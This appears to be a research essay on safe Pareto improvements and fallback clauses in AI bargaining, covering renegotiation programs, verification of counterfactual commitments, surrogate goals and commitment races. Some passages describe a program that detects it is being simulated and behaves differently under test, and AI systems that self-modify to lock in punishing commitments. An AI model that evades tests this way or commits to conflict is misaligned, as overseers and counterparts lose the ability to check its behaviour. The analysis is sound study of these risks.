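If Bob thinks Alice will yield with probability 0.75, the fallback leads him to insist instead of accepting 40. Without the fallback, Alice would get 60 whichever program she had submitted. With it, she gets 40 if her program yields and 0 if it stands firm. At Bob's odds, her average payoff drops from 60 to 30 while his rises from 40 to 45, so their combined payoff falls by 25. The clause still counts as an SPI because the loss comes from Bob changing his original program.

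At 0.60 the fallback makes no difference. At 0.90 it helps a firm Alice, who now gets 0 instead of −50, because Bob would have insisted anyway. A firm Alice who is unsure what Bob believes must therefore weigh a possible gain of 50 against a possible loss of 60. She benefits on average if Bob is more than 1.2 times as likely to insist regardless of the fallback as to insist because of it. A yielding Alice never reaches the point of failure, so the fallback can only hurt her.

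A more destructive war makes both effects larger. If war were worth −950 to each side, Bob would have to be 98 per cent sure that Alice would yield to risk it, and the fallback could lead him to bargain harder if his estimate were between 67 and 98 per cent. But a firm Alice would also gain 950 each time the fallback replaced a war that would have happened anyway. She would benefit overall even if such wars were only about a sixteenth as likely as the failures that the fallback caused.

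Alice can reason about her own demands as Bob does about his, so both of them may cause more negotiations to fail. In this game those failures may also be quite harmful, because a fallback worth 0 to each side may still lead to war half the time. If offering it more than doubled the number of failed negotiations, the countries would fight more wars with it than without it.

### What Bob's program can react to

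Bob can write a program that bargains harder only with opponents that have a clause, or he can bargain harder with everyone because he expects most opponents to have one.

The simple renegotiation program leaves little room for the first. When both sides have clauses, Bob's default never sees Alice's clause and can't respond to it. If Bob has no clause, his program reads Alice's program in full and could be tougher because of her clause. But her clause doesn't protect him unless he has one too. Failure still means war, so at q = 0.75 insisting is still worth 32.5 to him and accepting is worth 40. This is the sense in which DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would punish renegotiation.

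Conditional set-valued renegotiation, the version used in Theorem 3, is more exposed to harder bargaining. Each player's renegotiation function takes the other's as an input, so Bob's program can respond to how accommodating Alice's clause is. The PMM guarantee therefore depends on an argument that Bob gains nothing by using that information against her.

### Finnveden's objection

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that, for any fixed renegotiation set of Bob's, Alice's extension adds no outcome that benefits him at her expense. Bob therefore has no reason to punish her for it, and punishing her would make him worse off too.

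Lukas Finnveden pointed out a weakness in this argument. Bob chooses his set, and the extension can change which set is best for him.

With the earlier numbers, suppose both defaults demand the whole territory, so that the real bargaining takes place between the renegotiation sets. Bob can accept every split that leaves him at least 40, or only those that leave him at least 60. A firm Alice accepts only splits that leave her at least 60. A yielding Alice does the same, except that she goes down to 40 if Bob will accept nothing below 60. If Bob chooses the wider set, they agree on 60 for Alice and 40 for Bob. If he chooses the narrower set and Alice is firm, the sets do not overlap and the countries go to war. Bob faces the same choice as before, with sets in place of demands, and at q = 0.75 he chooses the wider set.

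Now suppose Bob expects Alice to use the PMP-extension, and his own program has it too. After a failure, the two extended sets meet at 0 each, so the worst Bob can get by choosing the narrower set is 0 instead of −50. He switches to it because this raises his expected payoff from 40 to 45. As the original argument says, the extension gives Bob nothing at Alice's expense for either choice of set, but his switch from one to the other harms her.

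According to DiGiovanni, the problem arises because the extended program offers the PMM to any counterpart that uses conditional set-valued renegotiation, however little the counterpart is willing to accept. The counterpart therefore has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively.

Theorem 3 still follows from its premises, but the objection calls Assumption 8(ii) into question. That assumption requires Alice to be certain that Bob will accept everything from her extended program that he would have accepted from the original. If Bob might profit from being less accommodating, Alice can't be certain of this just because he is rational. Without that certainty, the proof no longer shows that extending her program won't make her worse off.

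### Offering the fallback on a condition

The proposed fix is for Alice to add the extra fallbacks only if Bob doesn't respond to them by bargaining harder. If he would have accepted 40 had she offered no fallback, but insists on 60 because she offers one, he loses the fallback.

This changes Bob's calculation at q = 0.75. If he hardens his position, a failure now means war, so insisting is again worth 32.5 to him and he accepts 40. At q = 0.90 he would have insisted anyway, so he still qualifies for the fallback. The table shows Alice's payoff if she holds firm at 60.

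| Chance that Alice yields, in Bob's view | No fallback | Unconditional fallback | Fallback only if Bob hasn't hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.60** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **0.75** | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **0.90** | −50 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional offer is at least as good for Alice as either alternative in every row. It also gives a better reason for the no-punishment assumption. Alice no longer has to assume that Bob is indifferent to her offer. She can expect him not to bargain harder because he would then lose the fallback that made harder bargaining attractive.

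*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* already included a version of the condition in its informal discussion of the Costly War game. In that discussion, Aliceland bargains the same way whether or not a better outcome replaces war, and agrees to the replacement only if Bobbesia also bargains the same way in both cases. Aliceland also has to believe that if Bobbesia doesn't meet this condition, Bobbesia will bargain as it would have if Aliceland had proposed nothing. The formal definition of the PMP-extension contains no such condition.

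Writing this check into the programs may take some care. To find out whether Bob has hardened his bargaining, Alice's function has to compare his reply to her offer with his reply to a version of her function without the offer. His reply to the version without the offer is easy to compute. But his reply to the offer may depend on what her function would do, which in turn depends on his reply, and the programs have to be written so that this loop ends.

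The published theory does not yet resolve this objection. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda, Algorithm 2, the conditional set-valued program, should be reworked because its unconditional offer "invites exploitation". The agenda describes a conditional offer as an apparently straightforward fix, but adds that someone still has to confirm that it makes sense formally. A coauthor of the original result has called this fix promising but is not very confident that it works. The explanatory post used to list "mild assumptions on players' beliefs" among the theorem's requirements. In July 2026 its authors changed this to "arguably strong" assumptions and toned down their claims about how plausible those assumptions are.

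Even if the repair worked, Bob could still bargain harder in the second way. Alice's program can check how Bob's program would have treated an opponent who offered no fallback. But a program that demands 60 from everyone passes this test, though Bob may have written it that way only because he expects most opponents to offer a fallback.

Bob loses more by exploiting the offer this way, since he will end up at war with firm opponents who don't make one. Suppose a share s of opponents offer the fallback, and three-quarters of all opponents yield. Insisting against everyone then earns Bob 45 − 12.5(1 − s) on average, which exceeds 40 only if s is more than 0.6. If the offers are unconditional and Bob's program can identify the opponents who make them, he gains by hardening against those opponents, however rare they are. The repair therefore works best while fallback clauses are uncommon, because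 once they become standard Bob can count on them without checking for them.

### Reacting to the clause alone

The argument for the conditional offer also assumes that Bob sets his demands by looking closely at Alice's program. He may prefer not to, because accepting 40 whenever he finds that she won't move gives her a reason to commit to not moving. An agent worried about this kind of exploitation may ignore the details and respond only to coarse facts, such as whether the other side uses these clauses at all. DiGiovanni, who credits the point to James Faville and Finnveden, is particularly concerned about agents who don't use the clauses themselves and bargain harder against those who do.

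Suppose Bob has no clause and believes that people who add one are unusually anxious to avoid war. He thinks an Alice with a clause has a 90 per cent chance of yielding, and an Alice without one 75 per cent. He therefore insists against an Alice with a clause, where insisting is worth 49 to him, and accepts 40 from an Alice without one. A firm Alice gets 60 without the clause but −50 with it, because Bob then insists and has no clause to match hers.

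Making her offer conditional doesn't protect Alice here. Bob was never going to receive the fallback, so the threat of losing it can't restrain him. Her program treats him the same with or without the clause, but that doesn't help either, because he is responding to what the clause suggests about her character, which may be accurate. If firm Alices leave the clause out to avoid harder bargaining, most of the people who still use it will be yielding, and Bob's crude rule will become more reliable.

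The rule can also hurt Bob. If he is wrong about who uses clauses, he fights wars that a closer look would have prevented, and he can't recover anything through a fallback. Once nearly everyone has a clause, he can infer almost nothing from seeing one. The strength of the objection therefore depends on who adopts the clauses first and what others conclude about them, which the existing theorems don't address. The agenda lists the results' robustness to this objection for further research.

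### Two tests for unchanged demands

If fallbacks can raise demands, a counterpart has reason to ask for assurance before joining a scheme that provides them. The clause alone can't provide that assurance, because although it doesn't change demands that agents have already chosen, an agent that expects a fallback may choose a higher default. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore proposes two conditions on what it calls the full strategy, meaning the SPI together with the programs to which the agents apply it.

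Both conditions build on demand preservation, which means that adding the clause leaves each player's demands unchanged. Let pᵢ be player i's original program, pᵢ′ the same program after player i has applied the SPI, and d(p) the demands that a program p makes. The full strategy preserves demands if d(pᵢ′) = d(pᵢ) for every player i. Renegotiation programs preserve demands by construction, because they keep the default.

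The other part of each condition concerns the choice of pᵢ. Let cᵢ be the program that player i would have chosen if the other players had in fact used their original programs, without the SPI. Let bᵢ be the program that player i would have chosen if it had believed that they would do so. A full strategy that preserves demands then satisfies

1. **participation independence** if pᵢ = cᵢ for every player i;
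2. **foreknowledge independence** if pᵢ = bᵢ for every player i.

The first definition compares an agent's demands with those it would have made if its counterpart had not participated. The second compares them with those it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not participate. DiGiovanni presents both as working definitions that may change.

The agenda gives an example of an agent that passes the first test and fails the second.

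| Situation | What the agent demands |
|---|---|
| **The counterpart joins the scheme** | 60 per cent |
| **The counterpart stays out, but the agent didn't know this when it set its demand** | 60 per cent |
| **The agent knew beforehand that the counterpart would stay out** | 50 per cent |

The first two demands are equal, so whether the counterpart joins doesn't affect what the agent demands. But the agent would have demanded less without the hope of a fallback. The same is true of Bob if he demands 60 from everyone because he expects most of them to have clauses. He demands 60 from Alice whether or not she has a clause, but he would have accepted 40 had he known that she had none.

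### Why a counterpart might require each

Under participation independence, Bob's demands are the same whether or not Alice joins, so joining can't weaken her position compared with refusing. Suppose Bob demands 60 either way and Alice is firm. She gets −50 if she refuses and 0 if she joins, so she should join. But if Bob would have accepted 40 if Alice had refused, and demands 60 only because she has joined, then joining lowers her payoff by 60.

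In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, participation independence holds automatically for the simple renegotiation program. The players choose their programs independently, so Alice's choice can't influence Bob's, and his default responds only to her default. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, participation independence is enough for each player to prefer taking part. Those assumptions are still necessary because participation independence constrains only counterparts who join, not a Bob who stays out and reacts to coarse facts.

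Players who don't choose independently have to build the condition into their programs. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* mentions unpublished work on a rule for a game in which the players move in sequence. Each player uses the default it would have used if the others had been unwilling to renegotiate, and renegotiates only with counterparts whose defaults also meet this standard. The authors argue that players have an individual incentive to follow the rule, but the argument requires stronger assumptions about the players' beliefs.

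DiGiovanni reports that some researchers in the field consider foreknowledge independence important, but that the precise argument for it is less clear. One consideration is the risk of conflict with counterparts who stay out. Suppose such a counterpart demands 50 per cent. The agent in the table demanded 60 per cent because it counted on a fallback, so the two demands are incompatible and no fallback is available. If the agent had chosen its demand as though there were no fallback, it would have demanded 50 per cent and the two would have agreed. An agent that satisfies foreknowledge independence avoids this problem, so giving it a clause at least doesn't make conflict with counterparts who stay out more likely.

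The worked example suggests that fallbacks can also harm counterparts who do join. Under participation independence, joining is no worse for Alice than refusing, given the demands Bob has settled on, but the scheme as a whole may still be bad for her. A firm Alice facing a Bob who has come to rely on fallbacks gains 50 by joining, but if nobody had expected fallbacks, he would have accepted 40 and she would have had 60. Each Alice may therefore be right to join a practice that leaves firm Alices worse off than if it had never existed. Foreknowledge independence excludes this case because it ties Bob's demand to what he would have asked of an opponent without a clause.

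Caspar Oesterheld, who co-authored the original work on SPIs, has raised a related worry about surrogate goals, the harmless substitute goals that an agent adopts to deflect threats. Someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI with such a goal in twenty years might make many decisions differently in the meantime because they already count on its protection, and those decisions would shape what the AI can later demand. According to the agenda, the order of events therefore matters. An agent that adopts the surrogate goal before setting its demands still cares about the threats those demands may provoke, and so has a reason to be moderate, whereas an agent that sets its demands first knows that any threats will fall on something it doesn't value. Requiring foreknowledge independence would therefore make it more important to adopt surrogate goals before making other bargaining commitments.

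An agent that meets the requirement gives up some expected payoff. At q = 0.75, if Bob is sure that Alice has a clause, he expects 45 from insisting but has to settle for 40 if he bargains as though she had none. He may do so if others will otherwise refuse to offer him a fallback, but Alice would have difficulty checking. Bob might demand 60 because he has always been optimistic about Alice, or because he expects a fallback to protect him. If he would submit the same program in either case, Alice can't tell his reason from the code.

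## What the parties must be able to verify and know

The results so far assume that each player can read the other's program exactly, check that it follows a template, and count on the other to take part in the program game. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this an idealised framework and leave weaker assumptions to future work. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code "may be impractical". Some of these assumptions have workable substitutes. The hardest to replace is the assumption that each player can verify what the other would have done in other circumstances.

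### Recognising the other side's clause

A renegotiation program first checks whether the other program has a clause of the same form. If it misses a genuine clause, it plays its default, and the parties lose only the benefit of the fallback. This can easily happen when people write their programs separately. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one author writing "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writing "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". A program that compares texts won't recognise the other as a partner. The authors could agree on the wording beforehand, but not if they write at different times without talking.

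Accepting a fake clause is more dangerous. Suppose both defaults in the desert example demand the desert, and Bobbesia's program contains the text of a clause, but in a section that never runs. Aliceland's program finds the text and keeps Aliceland's army at home, so Bobbesia takes the desert. Bobbesia gets 2, but would get only 1 with a genuine clause, so it has a reason to counterfeit one. Oesterheld remembers something similar from an early tournament for programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some entries searched their opponent's code for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained such words but defected anyway. A safe check therefore has to establish that the clause controls what the program finally does.

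Judging programs by their behaviour instead of their text would help, but it is hard to say when two programs behave alike. Filan points out that the two cooperative programs above behave differently, because each cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against the other. Oesterheld accepts that researchers usually rely on an intuitive notion of this kind of robustness and don't define it formally.

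### Running the defaults without an endless loop

The program next works out what the two defaults would do against each other. This calculation leaves out the clauses, but it may still never end if each default begins by simulating the other. Theorists usually assume that it does end.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) constructs programs that simulate each other and still halt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but at every level the program has a chance ε of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. The programs further up then copy that cooperation. If ε is 5 per cent, the chain contains 19 simulations on average and reaches 100 less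 than 1 per cent of the time. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

The construction fails with three players, because each program must simulate two others. At the same ε, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so there are about 600 simulations at the tenth level. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and this count limits the depth of its simulations. It passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so they have fewer levels left and the process ends.

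If their defaults choose at random, renegotiation programs also need shared random numbers so that both compute the same default outcome. Suppose each program in the Scheduling Game uses its own random draws to compute that outcome. Player 1's program may calculate that the assistants would miss each other and switch to slot 3, while player 2's calculates that both would go to slot 1 and goes there. The clauses can therefore cause a missed meeting when the defaults alone might have led to a meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider only deterministic programs and call the extension to random ones straightforward. That seems right if both programs use the same draws.

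Some earlier proposals use proof instead of simulation, so a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. Simulation only requires running the network. A renegotiation clause could then be ordinary code wrapped around a network that serves as the default, so the other side also wouldn't have to find the default inside the network.

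### Proving what one would have done

Under the proposed repair to the PMM guarantee, Alice offers a fallback only if Bob doesn't bargain harder because of it. To check this, she needs to know both what Bob will do if she makes the offer and what he would do if she didn't. In the Costly War game, she can't learn this from his behavior after the offer, because a Bob who bargains harder in response to it then acts the same as one who would have bargained that way anyway.

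| | Demand if Alice offers no fallback | Demand if Alice offers a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady Bob** | 60 | 60 |
| **Hardening Bob** | 40 | 60 |

Alice either makes the offer or doesn't, so a single negotiation can't show her what happens in both cases. Agents must be able to verify precisely how a counterpart's commitment would have responded to commitments that nobody made. DiGiovanni calls this assumption "verifiable logical counterfactuals" and lists it among those that need more research.

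If Alice has Bob's program, she can run it once against a program that offers the fallback and once against a program that doesn't. She learns what she needs to know only if the program makes Bob's decisions. If Bob can overrule it, or if a cabinet decides by discussion, she has no program to run that determines the decision. A program that can distinguish a test from the real negotiation could demand 60 in both runs even if it would have given way to a real opponent who offered no fallback. The construction with shared random numbers prevents programs from detecting that they are in a simulation, but only if the simulator controls everything the simulated program receives.

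Bob's record is weaker evidence. If he negotiates often, Alice can compare what he demanded from people who offered fallbacks with what he demanded from people who didn't. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and the disputes where a fallback matters most may be too rare to leave much of a record.

An unreliable check can still deter Bob from hardening. Suppose he thinks Alice will yield with probability 0.75, and her check detects hardening with probability c. If she detects it, she withdraws the fallback, and failure to agree then means war. Bob expects 45 − 12.5c from insisting, so he prefers to accept 40 if c is above 0.4. The required reliability rises quickly with his confidence. If he thinks she will yield with probability 0.70, a c of 0.14 is enough to deter him, but at 0.80, c must exceed 0.8. False alarms also matter, because they remove a fallback that would have helped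 both players when Bob is steady and Alice is firm. Theorem 3 assumes certainty, so its guarantee doesn't cover players who rely on an imperfect check.

DiGiovanni suggests that the parties might be able to avoid the comparison. A developer could give an AI a surrogate goal to deflect threats and then leave all the bargaining to it. Counterparts might then only need to verify that the developer had changed the AI's goal, without working out what the AI would have demanded without the change. Whether this would work is an open question.

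A surrogate goal would replace one verification problem with another. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that showing that a representative acts on a different set of preferences seems to require a lot of transparency about how it makes decisions. A counterpart would also have to know that the developer wouldn't step in later. To compensate for some remaining doubt, DiGiovanni suggests that the target could respond to a threat against the surrogate goal as it would to a real threat that the threatener would lose, say, twice as much by carrying out. Making the harmless threat would then be attractive even to someone who wasn't sure that the target would take it seriously.

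### Promises that others can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld start with commitments that are easier to enforce. They call a commitment *ex post* verifiable if others can detect a breach by watching the game. A court can then punish a breach, or the player can lose its reputation, without anyone needing to know how the player decided.

The simplest kind is disarmament. In one example, Alice is a lawyer who can hide loopholes in a contract, so Bob insists on a simple contract that leaves less room for them. If Alice publicly renounces loopholes, Bob can accept a more flexible contract. They still bargain over the same demands, but for every combination of demands, each gets exactly 1 more than before.

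Another kind uses a token game, in which a prior agreement translates announced moves into real actions, as in the desert example. In the Seaway Dispute, two countries claim a shipping route opened by melting ice. Each can assert its claim to the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. The countries could instead each write "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper, reveal their papers at the same time and use a lottery to determine what happens.

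| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | Lottery that produces the token payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% joint control; 40% for each country to win a dispute over the full route |
| **Only country 1 sends its navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Country 1 wins a dispute over the full route with probability 2/3, country 2 with probability 1/3 |
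| **Both send their navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50% joint control, 50% war over the disputed part |

Here, a country wins a dispute over the full route if both countries claim all of it but only that country sends its navy. The winner gets 8 and the loser gets −1. If only country 2 sends its navy, the payoffs and probabilities in the second row are reversed.

Each country may be confident of getting 5 in the original game. No single agreement could satisfy both, because no outcome gives both more than 3.5. The token game can still appeal to them because it leaves neither country worse off for any pair of choices. Every token payoff is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2, so the countries face the same strategic problem on a different scale. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that they will therefore make the same choices as in the original game. Observers only have to check that the countries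 obey the lottery's result, and the lottery can use any source of randomness that both countries can see.

The remaining kind, default remapping, is the closest to a renegotiation clause. The players reveal what they would have done by default and promise to replace it according to a fixed rule. The table shows how hard it is to tell whether a game has a safe improvement of each kind. No efficient general method is known for the problems marked NP-complete or NP-hard.

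| Commitment | Difficulty of deciding whether a safe improvement exists |
|---|---|
| **Disarmament** | NP-complete, even if only one of two players disarms |
| **Token game with lotteries** | Polynomial time |
| **Token game without lotteries** | Polynomial time for any fixed number of players |
| **Remapping by one player** | NP-hard |
| **Remapping by all players** | Polynomial time |

If all players can remap, a safe improvement exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains possible after they rule out dominated actions, which are actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. A missed meeting in the Scheduling Game is such an outcome.

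Token games can't help in the Scheduling Game. To keep the strategic problem the same, each player's new payoff must equal the old one times a positive number, plus a constant. Slots 1 and 2 are already efficient, so player 1's payoffs of 3 and 1 from them can't change. The only multiplier and constant that preserve both payoffs are 1 and 0, so the payoff from a missed meeting stays at 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the same obstacle arises in any two-player game where default play could lead to two or more different efficient payoff pairs. It doesn't arise in the Seaway Dispute because the payoffs of 5 and 0 there can be improved.

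A renegotiation clause gets around this by changing what happens when the players disagree, while keeping the efficient outcomes the same. But this also changes the players' strategic problem, so something else must guarantee that they will bargain as before.

### What a court could enforce

A court or other observer could enforce much of a fallback clause. It could read two registered contracts, check that both contain the clause and name the same fallback, and see whether the parties carried it out. For that last step, it would check whether both assistants went to slot 3 in the Scheduling Game, or whether the loser of the lottery handed over the territory in simulated conflict.

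The default outcome is harder to establish. The players could write down their default choices in secret and reveal them simultaneously, but this proves only what they wrote. If every mismatch leads to slot 3, neither player gains by giving way. Each therefore writes down its preferred slot, even if it would have given way when a mismatch meant no meeting, and they always end up at slot 3.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that credibly revealing a default is "a strong assumption". They suggest it might hold, for example, when everyone knows that a player intends to copy a public figure's strategy or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. The default then depends on something the player doesn't control. Observers usually lack such evidence, so they can enforce the switch to the fallback but not the promise to bargain as though there were no fallback.

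### Private payoffs and disputed odds

The simple clause may need less than complete information, the assumption that the players know each other's payoffs. If each player names only fallbacks it prefers to the collision, a match shows that both prefer that fallback, even if neither knows how strongly the other prefers it.

The PMM guarantee requires the players to know more. After a missed meeting, player 1 adds only outcomes that pay player 2 exactly 1. Suppose the players can't use lotteries and player 1 wrongly believes that slot 3 pays player 2 1.5. Player 1 then leaves out slot 3 and adds only slot 1. Player 2 adds slots 2 and 3, so the sets don't overlap and the assistants fail to meet. The mistake removes the guarantee even though it affects only an outcome that both players would have accepted.

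Simulated conflict relies on shared odds of winning, but it can still work if the parties disagree somewhat about them. In the earlier example of the two kingdoms, the prize is worth 10 million gold pieces and war costs each side 2 million. Suppose the stronger side estimates its own chance of winning at 70 per cent and the weaker side estimates its own at 50 per cent. The stronger side then expects to gain 5 million from war and the weaker side 3 million. Both would do at least as well, by their own estimates, with any lottery that gives the stronger side between a 50 and a 70 per cent chance of the prize. Such a lottery exists as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 140 per cent, because war would cost the two sides a total of 40 per cent of the prize's value.

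Disagreement about the odds does make it harder to choose a particular lottery. If both sides put the odds at 60 to 40, those odds are an obvious choice. If they disagree, each can propose its own estimate as the true one, and the problem of rival fallbacks returns. Simulating the war doesn't avoid this, because the sides have to agree on the simulation's inputs, including weapons they may want to keep secret.

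Revealing a secret weapon could help two kingdoms agree on the odds of winning a war, but it could also help the rival prepare for a real one. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study a device that lets agents set conditions on what they disclose. A kingdom might reveal its weapon only to a rival whose program is committed to making a disclosure in return and to using the information only to set the lottery. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, conditional disclosure can lead to outcomes that are efficient given all the agents' private information, without a third-party mediator. They also show how to implement the device with programs that read one another. In the resulting equilibria, no agent can expect to gain more than a small amount by switching programs, given its beliefs about the others' private information.

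Their theorem concerns which equilibria are possible, so it doesn't show that agents with mistaken beliefs about each other's programs would reach an efficient one. It is still a conjecture that these ideas can also produce safe Pareto improvements when payoffs are private.

### Climate bills and smart contracts

DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two realistic settings that come close to a program game. In one, countries negotiating over the climate could pass bills that bind them to certain policies depending on the terms of other countries' bills. Bills are public and can use agreed wording, so each country could recognise the others' clauses. Observers could also check many of the resulting policies. But nobody can test what a parliament would have passed if no other country had offered a fallback, and a later parliament may repeal the bill.

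Smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain, could commit their owners to payments that depend on other people's contracts. If the code is public and the owner can't change it, others can run it on different inputs and see how it would have responded. This comes closer to what the theory requires, but only for assets that the contract controls. For example, a smart contract can't stop an army from crossing a border, but it can hand over a deposit if it receives a reliable report of the crossing.

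*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests another case, in which the programs are prompts that people write for language models. Anyone with the same model could test how a prompt responds to different opponents. The parties would still have to fix the model version and any randomness in its answers, since otherwise two runs of the same prompt might produce different default outcomes.

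### How current AI models reason about fallbacks

There is little evidence on how well AI models reason about such clauses. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni reports that the researchers found current models "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context, although the models helped with some conceptual tasks. He calls this anecdotal and gives no scores, and it may not apply to newer models. The Center plans to test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out a fallback later, fail to suggest one where it is clearly advisable, or misjudge whether a proposal is a safe Pareto improvement. It intends to begin with simple demonstrations, then move to negotiations between AI agents. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure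 how much the results will show about future systems.

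## What fallback clauses do to the race to commit first

A fallback clause limits the damage when two commitments conflict, but the parties may still commit before they know enough to avoid the conflict. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that when committing first is an advantage, agents will hurry to commit and may do so before they have thought carefully about what they are committing to. Kokotajlo warns that this is a problem for the design of artificial intelligence.

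### Why agents would hurry

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such agents don't care how their options came about, so they respond to a threat the same way whether or not the other side behaved badly in creating it. Kokotajlo calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect the same demand tomorrow, so even a child who cares only about consequences may refuse. But reputation matters less when the stakes of a single encounter are very high.

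Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must then swerve or crash.

Who commits "first" depends on what each agent knows when it decides, rather than on clock time. Agents learn about each other at their own pace, and each gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it decides. An agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what its opponent will do, and wants its opponent to learn of the commitment before deciding. This means that learning about an opponent can hurt an agent. If it discovers that the opponent will never yield, it has a reason to yield, whereas an agent that had already committed without knowing this would no longer have the choice. If opponents can also predict an agent's reasoning in detail, the agent can't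 bluff and is under even more pressure to stop thinking and commit.

Kokotajlo compares the race to commit to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to claim the larger share of a growing pot. Both gain if they let the pot grow, but each wants to claim it just before the other does. Similarly, agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits from committing a little earlier than the rest. An AI that would eventually become wiser than its designers may therefore make its most important commitments while it is still less wise than they are.

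People rarely fight over colliding commitments of this kind, but Kokotajlo gives reasons why AI systems might. A program can bind itself by changing its own code, and others may find its commitments easier to believe than a person's. Some systems may also be harder to retaliate against than any person, or may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. He describes his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held" and isn't sure the problem is big.

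### Commitments made in ignorance

In Kokotajlo's example of a collision, both sides mean to be reasonable. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and then each modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

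These two standards of fairness can differ considerably. Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives 50 to each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets two-thirds of 100, or about 67, and B gets two-thirds of 50, or about 33. If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, their demands add up to about 117, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

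DiGiovanni describes a simpler case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's, like Schelling's correspondents whose letters cross in the post. The demands then total 120 per cent, and neither successor can back down.

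A fallback clause can help here because the AIs don't have to see each other's commitments before making their own. If each AI commits to a matching clause along with its demand, their successors only have to read each other's instructions before the fighting starts.

### The advantage of being first

The clause makes this collision less damaging, but it doesn't remove the gain from moving first. Suppose only one AI has locked in its demand, and the other sees this while it can still choose. The second AI can accept 40 per cent or refuse, which leads to conflict if there is no clause and to the fallback if both have matching clauses. If the fallback is worth less to it than 40 per cent, it accepts in both cases. The first AI still gets 60 per cent, so it has the same reason to commit first.

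A fallback that gave the second AI more than 40 per cent would remove this advantage, because the second AI could then refuse. But the fallback behind the PMM guarantee never gives it that much.

The fallback clause can also make agents rush more to commit first. One of the few things that holds them back is the fear that both will rush and make incompatible commitments, and the clause can reduce that fear.

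### A model of rushing

Suppose two sides must divide 100, and each can either rush or wait. A side that rushes locks in a demand for 60 before seeing what the other has done. A side that waits accepts 40 if the other has rushed, and agrees to an even split if the other has also waited. If both rush, their demands conflict and each gets c. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the side whose choice appears on the left.

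| | The other side rushes | The other side waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Rush** | c, c | 60, 40 |
| **Wait** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

A collision without clauses means war, so c is −50. With matching clauses it leads to a fallback worth 0 to each side.

Let x be the chance that the other side rushes. Rushing then pays 60(1 − x) + cx on average, and waiting pays 50(1 − x) + 40x. In the symmetric equilibrium, both sides rush with the same probability and neither can do better by rushing more or less often. This requires the two averages to be equal, which gives

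x = 10 / (50 − c).

Clauses raise x from 10/100, or 0.10, to 10/50, or 0.20. In equilibrium, each side's expected payoff equals what it would get by waiting, 50 − 10x, so that payoff falls from 49 to 48. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of a collision.

| Payoff to each side from a collision | Chance that each side rushes | Chance of a collision | Each side's expected payoff |
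|---|---|---|---|
| **−950** | 1% | 0.01% | 49.9 |
| **−50 (war)** | 10% | 1% | 49 |
| **0 (fallback)** | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| **25** | 40% | 16% | 46 |
| **40** | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| **50** | 100% | 100% | 50 |

Until the fallback's value reaches 40, making collisions milder leaves both sides worse off on average, because they lose more from the extra rushing than they gain in each collision. Above 40, both sides always rush and always collide, so each gets the fallback's value. The fallback would have to be worth more than 49 to each side to be better than having no clause.

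The clause does remove the worst outcome, a payoff of −50. For the players, this doesn't make up for the lower average, because payoffs in game theory already reflect how strongly a player dislikes risk. Outsiders who would suffer in a war may still prefer the clause. But if the fallback is a coin toss between war and an even split, the chance of war doubles from 1 to 2 per cent.

### How much depends on the equilibrium

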